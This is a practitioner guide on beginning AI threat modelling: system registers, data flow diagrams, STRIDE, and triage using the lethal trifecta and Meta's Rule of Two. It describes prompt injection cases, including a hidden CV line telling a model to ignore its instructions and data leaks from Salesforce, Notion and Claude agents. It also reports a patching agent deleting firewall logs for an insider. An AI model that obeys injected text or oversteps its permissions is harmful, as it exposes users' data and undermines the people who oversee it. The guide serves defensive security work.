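# How to start threat modelling an AI system: scope, asset inventory and the choice of the first system

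## What threat modelling is, and what changes when a system contains AI

Threat modelling is the structured work of finding out what could go wrong with a system, who or what could cause it, and what to do first. It produces a threat model, which is a written account of the system, the threats to it, and what the team will do about each one. Teams prefer to do this at the design stage, because flaws cost less to correct then than in a finished product, but they can also do it for a system already in use.

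### The four questions

Adam Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, organises the work under four questions:

1. "What are we working on?" Here the team describes the system.
2. "What can go wrong?" Here it looks for threats.
3. "What are we going to do about it?" Here it chooses a response to each threat.
4. "Did we do a good job?" Here it reviews its own work.

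Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, refined the wording between 2006 and 2014 and asks people not to rephrase it. He chose "working on" over "building" because "building" can lead a team to analyse the whole product, including finished parts that are hard to change. "What are we going to do about it?" allows for responses other than a fix, since a team can reduce, remove, accept or transfer a risk, and may drop a feature altogether. "Did we do a good job?" covers whether the work found anything useful and whether it took a reasonable amount of time.

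With a first AI system, most of the effort goes into the question "What are we working on?", and the rest depends on the answer. *Threat Modeling* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, 2006) told developers that getting the diagram of the system right was key to getting the threat model right. In an AI system, much of what matters never appears in the design documents because the software assembles it at run time. This includes the text that reaches the model, the documents behind an answer, and the actions available to the model. A team that skips this question tends to end up with a list of threats that would apply to any chatbot.

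Threat modelling differs from red teaming, in which testers attack a running system to learn which weaknesses they can exploit. It also differs from a compliance assessment, which compares a system with a fixed list of requirements from a law, standard or contract. A system can pass a compliance assessment even if nobody has examined the threats specific to its design.

### The basic vocabulary

An asset is something of value that needs protection. A threat is something that could go wrong with it, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets the threat happen, and a control is a measure that makes the threat less likely or less harmful. Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant that can issue refunds. The shop's money is an asset. One threat is that a customer obtains a refund for someone else's order. The vulnerability might be a refund function that accepts any order number, and the control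 might be ordinary code that checks that the order belongs to the person asking. Usage varies, and Hernan and colleagues concede that even "threat" is open to interpretation. Shostack avoids arguing over the term by continually asking what can go wrong.

A data flow diagram shows how data moves through the system, using four types of element. An external entity is a person or some code outside the team's control, such as the customer. A process is running code that receives, changes or redirects data. A data store holds data, temporarily or permanently. A data flow is the movement of data between any of these. *Data Flow Diagrams 3.0*, from the Shostack + Friends Blog, represents these as a rectangle, a rounded rectangle, a pair of parallel lines and an arrow, respectively.

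Software designers drew these diagrams in the 1970s. Security engineers later added the trust boundary, a dashed or dotted line that marks where data or control passes between parts with different privileges or owners. Anything that crosses the boundary may need a check on who sent it, what the sender is allowed to do, and whether the content is safe to use.

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat whose initials spell its name. Hernan and colleagues pair each kind with the security property it breaks. The examples below come from the imaginary shop.

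| Category | Meaning | Property it breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | Authentication | Someone writes to the assistant as another customer |
| Tampering | Changing data without authority | Integrity | Someone alters a help article that the assistant uses |
| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | Non-repudiation | An employee denies approving a refund, and the log names only the assistant |
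| Information disclosure | Leaking data to people with no right to it | Confidentiality | A reply contains another customer's address |
| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading the system | Availability | A flood of long messages uses up the assistant's capacity |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | Authorisation | A customer gets a refund that only a manager may grant |

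The team goes through the diagram element by element. Hernan and colleagues check processes against all six categories, data stores and data flows against tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and external entities against spoofing and repudiation.

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends STRIDE to novices but warns that it does not replace thinking like an attacker. Hernan and colleagues add that nobody can yet show that parts which are safe separately stay safe when joined, and that threats often appear only when the parts are joined. This problem matters more for AI systems, which consist largely of joined parts.

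### The parts of an AI application

Most AI applications now in question use a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and generates more text. Around it sits a good deal of ordinary software. When a customer asks the shop's assistant about a late parcel, the request passes through roughly these parts:

1. The user sends a message. The user may be a customer, an employee or another program.
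2. The application, for instance a website or a mail add-in, establishes who the user is and accepts the message.
3. Prompt assembly joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's message and any other material into the model's input, the prompt.
4. Retrieval supplies some of that material. It fetches documents at run time, here perhaps the shop's delivery policy, and adds them to the prompt. Practitioners often call this RAG, for retrieval-augmented generation.
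5. Memory supplies more: notes or earlier conversations that the application has kept.
6. The model processes the prompt and generates a response, which may be an answer or a request to use a tool.
7. Tools are functions or services that the model can call, such as a database query, a refund or an email. The application runs the tool and usually puts the result back into the prompt, and the model runs again.
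8. The output goes to the user, or into another system that acts on it.

The order varies, because some applications retrieve documents before the model runs, while others give the model retrieval as a tool. A predictive model, such as one that scores card payments for fraud, has a much shorter path. It takes in a record and outputs a score, usually with no prompt or tools.

An agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions with limited human intervention. The shop's assistant is hardly an agent if it only drafts replies for an employee to send, but it is one if it looks up an order, decides on a refund and pays it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a joint guide by six national security agencies dated April 2026, adds that some agents can create further agents to handle parts of a task.

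Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data sources. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for the separate connections developers had been writing for each data source. A developer puts the data or tool behind an MCP server, and the AI application connects to that server as a client. Under the July 2026 specification, each tool call is a self-contained web request with the tool's name and arguments. The name is also in a header, so a gateway can allow or refuse the call without parsing the body.

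A security team is likely to encounter MCP. The project's own announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits. Automated builds add to that number, so it is a poor measure of live systems, but it does show that developers use the standard widely.

### Three changes that Microsoft names

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* (February 2026) names three characteristics that distinguish AI systems from the software that engineers designed threat modelling for.

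Nondeterminism means the same input can produce different outputs. One successful test therefore proves little, and a team has to consider a range of behaviour, including rare and severe failures. Microsoft adds that models perform unevenly across languages, dialects and cultural contexts, so even without an attacker, an assistant that behaves well in English may fail in a language its developers never tried.

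Models have an instruction-following bias because developers train them to be helpful and compliant. The same training makes them easier to manipulate when their input mixes instructions with data.

The last characteristic is that tools and memory expand the harm a model's errors can cause. A model that only writes text can mislead a reader. A wrong output from a model with tools can trigger a payment or delete a file, and the error can resurface in later conversations if the model has memory.

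Of the three, nondeterminism changes the diagram least. It mostly affects testing and how a team thinks about likelihood. The other two require new elements and boundaries. Microsoft treats prompt assembly as a security boundary because trust assumptions accumulate there unnoticed. For example, a developer may add a document source one month and a memory feature the next, and nobody asks again who can write to them. Microsoft also reports that many teams find failures more often in the gaps between components than at the obvious boundaries. It gives no figures, but the claim is consistent with what Hernan and colleagues wrote about joined systems twenty years earlier.

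### Why prompt injection is possible

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that comparing it to SQL injection is dangerous because of how the two technologies work. Security staff who know web applications often make this comparison. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field.

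Developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which make the database engine treat a user's input as data and never as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the whole prompt, including the developer's instructions and any email from a stranger, as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts which token is likely to come next. Developers can mark the untrusted text and train the model to prioritise their instructions. Both measures make an attack harder, but neither guarantees that the model will ignore instructions in the untrusted text.

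In direct injection, the attacker prompts the system directly. The six agencies give the example of an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch everywhere and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it and nothing checks whether the insider's do.

In indirect injection, the attacker's instructions arrive in content that the model processes. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs. One candidate, who has never had access to the recruiter's system, hides a line of text in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

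Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting for them. They can usually fix such a program. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so some of the risk always remains. He says only that complete mitigation may never come, and his argument is about current models and doesn't prove anything about future ones. This uncertainty hardly matters for a first threat model, which can safely assume that anyone who can get text into the prompt can use every tool the model can call. The damage to plan for is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

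Microsoft lists separating instructions from untrusted content among its mitigations, but David C says this separation can only be partial inside the prompt. Both advise limiting what the system can do when the model goes wrong, and David C wants those limits in ordinary code, outside the model. He also passes on a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

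### What carries over unchanged

The six agencies, from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States (which has two), advise organisations to manage AI risks within their existing security frameworks rather than treat AI security as a separate discipline. They write that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems" that run on software and hardware, operate over networks and face many of the same threats as other systems.

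Much of threat modelling stays the same for a system that contains AI, including the four questions, the diagram elements and STRIDE. Prompt injection does not require a seventh STRIDE category, because it is a way to carry out threats that STRIDE already covers, such as information disclosure or elevation of privilege. The agencies' prerequisites for deploying agents would be familiar to any security department: strong authentication, least privilege (the minimum access that a task requires), credentials that expire, isolated environments, checks on suppliers and a tested plan for incidents.

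The same agencies say, however, that analysing an agent component by component is insufficient, because risks often emerge from the interactions between parts. They also note that rules designed for human staff do not always work for software that acts by itself. The US National Security Agency, one of the six, goes further in its *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). It says that authentication, authorisation and input validation remain necessary, but that agentic systems bring risks that established defences do not adequately address.

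So the agencies differ from Microsoft less than it first appears, since Microsoft stresses what is new in the analysis and the agencies stress who should do it and within which framework. The agencies' position on organisation is stronger, because the controls that best contain a manipulated model are mostly old ones. For example, a refund limit in ordinary code holds whatever the prompt contains. But a team that relies only on its old diagrams will not know where to put that limit, because those diagrams omit prompt assembly, memory and tool permissions.

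The team first finds the AI systems the organisation runs and enters them in a register. It then chooses one system, writes a one-page statement of what the analysis will cover, and lists what the system holds and depends on. Next, it draws the data flows and trust boundaries, and maps what the agents and tools can read, change or send. All these steps help answer the question "What are we working on?". After that, the team writes down the first threats, ranks them and decides what to do about each.

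## Finding the AI systems an organisation runs

An AI system register lists the AI systems an organisation uses, with one record per system. A security team making its first register usually knows about the systems that went through a formal project, such as the shop's support assistant. It is less likely to know about the summary feature that a software supplier switched on in last month's update, or the free chatbot that someone in finance uses to tidy up reports. The first register can be incomplete, as long as the team can use it to choose a system and start analysing it.

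### What counts as one entry

Official definitions of AI are too broad to narrow the search much. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, includes any engineered system that generates content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, does not define AI, and its examples include search engines and scheduling software. Read literally, both would cover the shop's spam filter. A team can list background functions like that on one shared line of the inventory and keep full records only for systems that use a language model or influence decisions about people or money.

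The unit of counting makes a bigger difference. Suppose the imaginary shop runs the following:

| What the shop runs | Type | Model | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support assistant on the website | Product feature | A | 2: one for orders, one for refunds |
| Chat assistant for employees | Staff assistant | A | 6 that employees have set up |
| Coding agent | Coding agent | A and B | 20, one on each developer's laptop |
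| Ticket summaries in the helpdesk software | AI function inside purchased software | Supplier has not said | 0 |
| Fraud scoring | Predictive model | The shop's own | 0 |
| Total | 5 applications | 4 models | 28 agents |

The shop has four, five or 28 AI systems, depending on how they are counted, so two departments can report different totals to the board and both be correct. The count of four drops to three if the helpdesk supplier turns out to use model A.

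A register for threat modelling works best with one entry per application. A list of models would put the support assistant and the staff assistant on one line, although only one of them can pay refunds to strangers. A list of agents would repeat the coding agent 20 times, with the same settings and threats. Models and agents still belong in the register, as fields in each application's entry.

Each entry in the inventory is an application with one purpose, one owner and one set of access rights. The team splits an entry when two parts of it differ in the data they read, the actions they can take or the account they run under. If one of the six agents in the staff assistant reads invoices from a shared mailbox and prepares payments, it gets its own entry, and the other five can share one. If one developer has given their installation of the coding agent a password for the live customer database,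 that installation also gets its own entry.

### What to record

Ten fields are enough for a first register. The right-hand column shows the record for the support assistant.

| Field | Why the team needs it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Someone has to answer questions and accept the remaining risk | Head of customer service |
| Purpose | Without it, nobody can tell misuse from normal use | Answers order questions and pays small refunds |
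| Status | A pilot is easier to change than a live system, and a retired one may still have data and working keys | Live |
| Model and supplier | The supplier's breaches, outages and model updates affect the system | Model A, over the internet from its supplier |
| Data read | This is what a leak could expose | Orders, addresses, help articles |
| Source of untrusted content | Whoever can write this content can attempt prompt injection | Customer messages, product reviews |
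| Tools and actions | These set the worst result of a manipulated model | Order lookup, refund, email |
| Identity used | The account determines what the system can reach and whose name appears in the logs | One shared service account |
| Users affected | Harm can reach people who never use the system | All customers |
| Legal class | Some uses bring legal duties | Not yet checked |

Untrusted content means any text, image or file that someone outside the system's control can write or alter. In the first pass, the team only needs to record whether the system reads untrusted content and whether its tools can change or send anything, with one example of each. It can list the full permissions later, when it maps what the agents can do.

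The team can fill in four details later. The exact model version changes often and rarely affects which system the team analyses first. The identity can take days to trace, and a rough guess at the number of users is enough at first. Determining the legal class usually requires a lawyer, partly because an organisation's role can change. ETSI notes that an organisation deploying someone else's system can count as a provider under the EU AI Act if it changes the system. But if a system helps to decide who gets a job, a loan or a medical appointment, the team should refer the legal question to the lawyers at once.

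Any field can be marked "unknown", but an unknown owner on a live system counts as a finding. It also helps to record when each system was last checked and which source led the team to it, because the team can later use the sources to estimate how many systems it has missed.

### Where to look

Each source reveals some kinds of system and hides others, so a team needs several.

Procurement and expense records show paid subscriptions, and the cost centre usually identifies an owner. Expense claims are worth searching separately because employees often buy a single licence on their own card. These records miss free software. Rowe, in *Risks of ‘Shadow AI’*, reports a November 2025 survey of 2,000 people in the UK and US in which 58% of those using unapproved AI tools relied on free versions. BlackFog, a cybersecurity company, commissioned the survey, so the figure is only tentative evidence,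 but free tools are probably not rare. Purchase records also contain little information about AI features included in products the organisation already pays for.

Sign-on records and OAuth grants are probably the best place to begin. Many organisations give employees one work login for all their services, and the administrator can list the AI services that people sign in to with it. OAuth is a standard that lets a user authorise one service to act on their account in another without handing over a password. When an employee clicks "allow" so that a meeting assistant can read their calendar and mail, the mail system records a grant that lists the permissions. A team can export these grants in an afternoon, and they show access to company data as well as use. In the BlackFog survey, 51% of employees said they had connected AI tools to other work systems without IT approval. These records do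 not include tools that people use through personal accounts, and a grant may remain for years after an employee stops using the tool.

API keys and cloud bills help to identify the AI systems that the organisation's own developers have built. An API key is a secret string that a program sends to identify itself to a service, such as one run by a model supplier. The supplier's account page lists the keys and the spending on each, and the cloud provider's invoice lists charges for hosted models. Several applications that share one key may look like a single system. If a model runs on the organisation's own servers, its cost is included in general computing costs, so the search can miss a fraud-detection model, for example, entirely.

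The team can find many of the organisation's AI systems by searching its code repositories for software libraries that call language models or train predictive models, the web addresses of model suppliers, and configuration files that connect agents to MCP servers. This search finds live applications, applications in development and many abandoned experiments. It misses agents that employees build on a supplier's website without writing code.

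Network and endpoint logs cover consumer tools on company devices, including tools that employees use through personal accounts. The team looks for connections to known AI services and for installed programs and browser extensions. The NCSC's *Shadow IT* (2023) lists several products that help, including network scanners, cloud access security brokers (which sit between employees and cloud services) and unified endpoint management. It warns that enrolling many kinds of device in a large organisation takes a lot of work. The logs don't cover private phones, and they miss most AI functions inside purchased software because the employee's browser connects to the same address as before and the supplier's server contacts the model. Staff monitoring raises privacy questions, so the team should agree with the legal and personnel departments on what it will look at.

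For purchased software, someone has to read the vendor's release notes and the product's administration settings, though release notes won't show changes that the supplier doesn't announce. This reading is slow, so the team can limit the first pass to the ten or twenty products with the most sensitive data. Rowe also cites a warning from Zscaler, which sells network security, that embedded AI features are often active by default and escape older filters. Zscaler profits if customers believe this, but checking it for one product takes a few minutes.

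That leaves asking the staff, the only source that reliably explains why a tool is in use. A short form is enough:

1. Which AI tools have you used for work in the past month, including free ones and those on your own phone or account?
2. What kind of information did you put into them?
3. Have you connected any of them to your email, files or another system?
4. What do they let you do that the approved tools do not?

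People will leave out tools they do not think of as AI, and tools they are afraid to mention.

The search should cover approved tools as well as unapproved ones. LBC's *Sensitive data exposed through workplace AI* reports another survey for BlackFog, of 400 security decision-makers at larger British and American companies. Nearly half said AI had exposed sensitive information at their organisation, and 77% of those said an approved tool was involved. While 62% of respondents could identify the users or departments sending data to AI tools, only 48% could produce records of the types of data sent. BlackFog has an interest in these findings because it sells a remedy, but a register that lists only unapproved tools would still omit the systems with the most legitimate access to company data.

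### What the 71% figure measures

Shadow AI is AI used for work without the organisation's approval or knowledge. The NCSC published a blog post about it on 7 September 2026. Professional Security Magazine's *NCSC on 'Shadow AI'* reports that the agency treats it as a form of shadow IT, an older term for equipment and services that an organisation does not know it depends on. The main worry is that when an employee pastes company information into a consumer service, the organisation has less control over that information, because the supplier may store it or use it to improve the service. Mondaq's *Shadow AI* describes another risk from the same post, which matters more for agents. AI tools are complex software, and an attacker who exploits a flaw in one may reach the data inside it.

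According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, the NCSC expects shadow AI to persist because employees adopt new services faster than organisations can assess them and offer alternatives. The post cites research that found 71% of UK employees had used AI tools their employer had not approved.

Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports that 71% of employees surveyed "have used unapproved consumer AI tools at work", and that 51% do so every week. The polling company Censuswide surveyed 2,003 UK employees aged 18 and over in October 2025, including at least 500 from large businesses and 500 from the public sector. Others often leave out the word "consumer" when they repeat the 71% figure.

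The 71% is the share of people who have used such tools at least once. It does not show how many tools are in use, so an organisation where everybody uses the same chatbot would score as high as one with hundreds of different services. It does not specifically cover agents or AI functions inside purchased software, and it does not measure how much sensitive data went into the tools or whether any harm followed. Microsoft sells workplace AI, and its announcement argues that only "enterprise-grade" AI is adequate.

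*Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports a quite different figure, with 27% of government professionals using AI tools their organisation has not sanctioned. The two surveys asked different questions of different populations, so their figures do not contradict each other, but neither is a good estimate for any particular organisation. Both are high enough to make looking for unapproved use worthwhile. Microsoft's respondents also gave reasons that suggest where to look: 41% said they were used to the tools from private life, and 28% said their company offered no approved option.

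### Why the NCSC advises against blame

In its 2023 guidance on shadow IT, the NCSC tells security staff to take a "positive and no-blame approach". It warns that if a manager punishes one employee for using an unapproved service, colleagues who use similar services will keep quiet, and the organisation will know less about what its staff use. It adds that most shadow IT comes from people trying to get their work done with inadequate tools, and is seldom malicious.

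Mondaq reports that the 2026 post similarly says that employees are much less likely to turn to shadow AI where the organisation encourages open communication about security. Neither piece of advice rests on a measurement. The argument is still convincing, because the staff form depends on honest answers, and free tools on private phones may leave no other trace.

Mondaq also advises employers to set out the consequences of breaking the AI policy, which can conflict with a no-blame approach. An organisation can do both if it treats past and future use separately. It can promise not to discipline anyone for a tool they declare by a given date, then decide quickly whether to approve or replace each declared tool. The NCSC's guidance stresses speed here, since employees whose requests go unanswered find their own solutions. The form should also go to senior managers. In the BlackFog survey that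 Rowe reports, 69% of the most senior executives put speed ahead of privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff.

### What the standards ask for

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. Provision 5.1 says that developers, system operators and data custodians "shall maintain a comprehensive inventory of their assets", including how the assets depend on and connect to each other. Provision 3.1 says that developers and system operators shall analyse threats and manage risks, review this work regularly, and address attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning (corrupting the data that a model learns from). Even an organisation that only uses AI components from other companies is probably a "system operator", so the relevant parts of the code would apply to it.

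The UK government wrote the code partly as a basis for an international standard. ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, repeats both provisions almost word for word, as 5.2.1-1 and 5.1.3-1. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. The catalogue entry for the Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), shows it as valid from 31 December 2025 and lists no related directive or regulation. Adoption as a national standard does not by itself make compliance a legal duty, though a customer or regulator may still ask for it.

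The inventory provision is about assets and their connections, so a register of AI systems does not satisfy it. The asset list for each system covers these, and the register records which systems need a list. Neither the code nor the standard prescribes which fields the inventory should have or how to find what belongs in it.

Both documents also require threat modelling to address the risks that arise when someone implements or updates a setting or configuration option, at any stage of the system's life. If an administrator switches on an AI function in the helpdesk software, for example, the security team has to model the risks of that change, and the function should be added to the register that day.

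NIST's draft profile applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The part on securing AI covers AI systems, their supply chains, and the other systems and data they rely on. It expressly includes AI that organisations buy and AI built into other systems. NIST published the preliminary draft in December 2025, and Collins (2025), in *NIST Releases Draft AI Cybersecurity Framework for Public Comment*, reported that an initial public draft would follow in 2026. NIST then held a workshop in January and three online sessions in April and May. Its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, gives the status as "Reviewing Comments" and lists no later draft. The change from "AI" to "SI" in the title can confuse people searching for the document. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that the Trump administration refers to AI as super intelligence, or SI.

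### Whether agents outrun any list

One objection to a register is that it will be out of date before anyone has finished it, because employees can create an agent in minutes and some agents create others. ITPro's *UK firms left in the dark over what workers are sharing* repeats a claim from SailPoint, which sells identity software, that UK businesses add as many as 10,000 agents and machine identities each month. That figure is no basis for planning, because machine identities include ordinary servers and scripts, and it is unclear from the article whether the figure describes one large business or all of them. But in the survey that LBC reports, 56% of security decision-makers said that autonomous agents fell outside their organisation's existing controls. Even if the true share is half that, the objection deserves an answer.

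It is correct about lists of individual agents, since a sub-agent that exists for four minutes will never appear in a quarterly spreadsheet. It applies less to a list of applications, which changes when somebody buys, builds or switches on something. The shop could go from 28 agents to 280 without adding a sixth application, although the team would have to check whether any of the new agents had different access and needed its own entry.

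A dated list takes little effort to compile, and people can add details that no scanner can detect, such as each system's purpose and owner, but it can become outdated between updates. Continuous discovery shortens that gap by using software to monitor sign-ons, network traffic or cloud accounts and report new AI services as they appear. A person must still identify each service's owner and purpose, and the software misses anything its sensors do not cover. Most claims about how much these products find come from the companies that sell them. A team can test a product by running a trial and checking how many of the systems already in its register the product detects.

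The joint guide from the six security agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, recommends a trusted registry of agents. Each agent has its own cryptographic identity, which the registry ties to an authorised role. The organisation periodically compares the registry with the agents that are running, and its systems deny access to any agent or key that is not listed. If somebody forgets to register an agent, it fails and its creator comes to the security team to ask why, whereas an agent missing from a dated list would keep working unnoticed.

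For agents with access to important systems, the registry is the better answer to the sceptic, but it takes much longer to put in place because every service that agents use has to check identities, and agents that share keys need separate ones. An agent that works through an employee's own login looks like the employee and passes the check. The registry also doesn't stop someone from pasting a customer list into a consumer chatbot. Refusing unlisted agents before the registry is nearly complete will interrupt legitimate work, so it makes sense to spend a few weeks logging which agents would be refused before blocking any.

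A first-time team should therefore start with the dated list and rerun the low-effort searches every month. Where agents can move money, change records or reach sensitive data, the team should also introduce the registry, using the list for its first entries.

### When to stop

Ten working days is a reasonable limit for the first register. No standard sets this number, and a very large organisation may prefer to apply it to one division at a time. The order of the work matters more than its exact length. The team sends out the staff form on the first day because people need time to answer it. While waiting for replies, the team exports the sign-on records and OAuth grants and goes through the bills, then checks purchases, code, logs and release notes. It spends the last two days tracing owners and filling in the first-pass fields.

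The team should stop searching on the tenth day at the latest. It can stop sooner if two sources in a row turn up no possible candidate for the first analysis, meaning a system that handles sensitive data, reads untrusted content or can take actions. If the team finds a live system that can pay money or delete data and has no owner, it should interrupt the search so that someone can take charge of that system immediately.

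Work on a register usually stalls because the team adds too many columns, debates whether a spreadsheet formula counts as AI, or holds back the whole list because one supplier has not named its model. In each case, the team can fix this by entering "unknown" and moving on.

The overlap between two lists gives a rough estimate of how many tools are still missing. Suppose the sign-on records show 30 AI tools and the staff form shows 24, with 12 on both lists, so the team has found 42 different tools. The sign-on records contain half of the tools that staff named (12 of 24). If they also contain half of all tools, the total is about 60, and about 18 are still undiscovered. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that being on one list does not affect a tool's chance of being on the other, which is doubtful here. Sign-on records do not show tools that employees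 use through personal accounts, and employees are probably less willing to declare those tools, so the real total may well be higher than 60.

An estimate of 18 missing tools justifies repeating the search next month, but the team can start the first analysis without waiting. It can score the entries it has, even those with unknown fields, and add any system it finds later to the queue.

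## Choosing the first system to analyse

A team can choose the first system to analyse in two stages. It first sorts the whole register of the organisation's systems with three yes-or-no questions, which takes an afternoon because the register already has fields for the answers. It then speaks to the owners of the systems at the top and ranks those systems, mainly by the harm they could cause.

GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, uses a similar two-stage process. Under its *Security Review Framework*, product teams answer a few triage questions and then, depending on their answers, a longer questionnaire that produces a risk score. The security team reviews projects with critical or high scores, while teams whose projects have medium or low scores get guidelines to apply themselves.

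### Three questions for the whole register

1. Does the system read untrusted content?
2. Can it reach sensitive data or systems?
3. Can it change something or send data out?

A system goes into the top group if an outsider can get instructions into it, it can reach something worth stealing or damaging, and it has the means to do either. Systems that meet two of these conditions come next, and the rest can wait. A condition marked "unknown" counts as met until someone checks.

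The answers should describe what the system can do, which may be more than its designers intended. Attacks Willison has collected on his blog show how easily a team could answer "no" by mistake.

In one case, researchers attacked AgentForce, an AI agent from the business software company Salesforce, by typing instructions into a public web form for sales enquiries. The text stayed in the customer database as an ordinary record until an employee asked the agent about it. An internal database therefore counts as untrusted content if outsiders can add to it, even through a form.

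The ability to send data out is easier to overlook. A system has it if it can make any request to the outside, including loading an image. A researcher hid text in a PDF that told the agent in Notion, a note-taking product, to collect client names and revenue and put them into a web search. The search request sent the data to a server the attacker controlled. The Claude chat assistant could open only web addresses that came from the user, its search results or pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul got around this by building a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and persuading the assistant to spell out the user's name by following the links. He also obtained the user's home city and employer before Anthropic closed the gap.

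For the second question, a rough look at what the system's account can open is enough.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The questions come from two short publications about agents. Willison (2025) warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. He listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated the attack, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by blocking the route by which the data left.

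Four months later the idea became a design rule in Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

A new session starts with an empty context, without anything the agent read earlier. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not work autonomously. A person must approve what it does, or the developer must provide another reliable check.

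Meta's example is an agent that manages someone's inbox. A spam email could contain instructions to gather private messages and forward them to the attacker. The developer can remove untrusted input [A] by letting the agent read mail only from trusted senders, or remove access to private data [B] by running it in a test environment with no real data. To restrict external communication [C], the developer can let the agent send email only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft.

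The trifecta covers only data theft. If a customer tricks a support agent into paying a false refund, the trifecta does not apply, because no data has to leave. Meta's version covers this case because it adds sensitive systems to the second property and changes of state to the third. Willison tells users to avoid the combination entirely, while Meta allows it under supervision. The sorting questions use Meta's wider wording, but only to choose which system to examine first, not to decide whether the organisation may run it.

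Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, first praised the rule for closing the gap in his own scheme. He then objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of [A] and [C] as "safe", although an agent that reads a stranger's text and can change things may do harm without any private data. One of the rule's authors replied that it sets a minimum for preventing the worst results of prompt injection, not a sufficient level of security. The author added that [B] includes any system that matters, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter. Meta replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

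This reply depends on a strict reading of [B]. Suppose an agent reads comments from strangers and posts on a company's public social media account. The answer to the second question is yes, even though the account holds no secrets, because a false announcement could do serious damage and that makes the account a sensitive system.

Neither publication gives a complete test for trustworthy content. Meta suggests accepting email only from people such as close friends, but an attacker can take over a friend's account, and friends forward messages from strangers. The register's definition of untrusted content is stricter, so it is safer for sorting.

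New evidence also suggests that human approval, Meta's main fallback, is a weak safeguard. Willison reports a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission for its actions. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic calculated that its own "auto mode", in which software makes the decision, would have blocked 89% of the commands. The company has an interest in that comparison, but the low refusal rate is reason enough not to change a "yes" to a "no" just because a person approves the system's actions.

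Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode with 72 prompt injection scenarios. None of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models. If this result held generally, the first question would matter much less. But even if the attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4% (three divided by 720, a standard approximation for the 95% upper limit). They were not independent, because they reused the 72 scenarios, and dividing by 72 instead gives about 4%. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that auto mode could stop an attack in which a malicious software package tells the agent to run a harmless-looking setup command.

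Earlier results support his caution. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods as they went. Willison recounts that they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. For now, a model's resistance to prompt injection should not change the answer to any of the three questions.

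### Ranking the top group

The team ranks the top group using five criteria, in this order:

1. **Worst credible harm.** The team should be able to describe each step that leads to the harm, using access the system has today. This rules out disasters that are merely imaginable.
2. **Number of people affected**, including non-users such as rejected job applicants.
3. **Whether the design can still change**, for example by removing a tool or adding a check.
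4. **A cooperative owner.** Someone has to explain the system and carry out the fixes.
5. **A coming launch or contract decision.** The organisation has the most influence over a supplier before it signs or renews.

The first two criteria determine the order, and the other three break ties. If the fourth had more weight, owners could avoid an analysis by refusing to help. If the owner of the most harmful system won't cooperate, the team should raise it with the owner's manager.

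A short interview with each owner provides most of the answers. Mozilla's *Rapid Risk Assessment* is a ready-made format for this interview and takes about 30 minutes. The analyst spends one minute on names, five on how the service works, and five to ten on the data it handles. The analyst then spends five to ten minutes asking what would happen if all the data became public, if it were wrong, and if it or the service were unavailable. Recommendations take another five minutes. The analyst assigns each bad outcome an impact level. Coverage in the mainstream news counts as maximum impact, coverage in the technical press as high, and a few complaints as medium. If any impact is high or maximum, the analyst proposes a fuller threat model.

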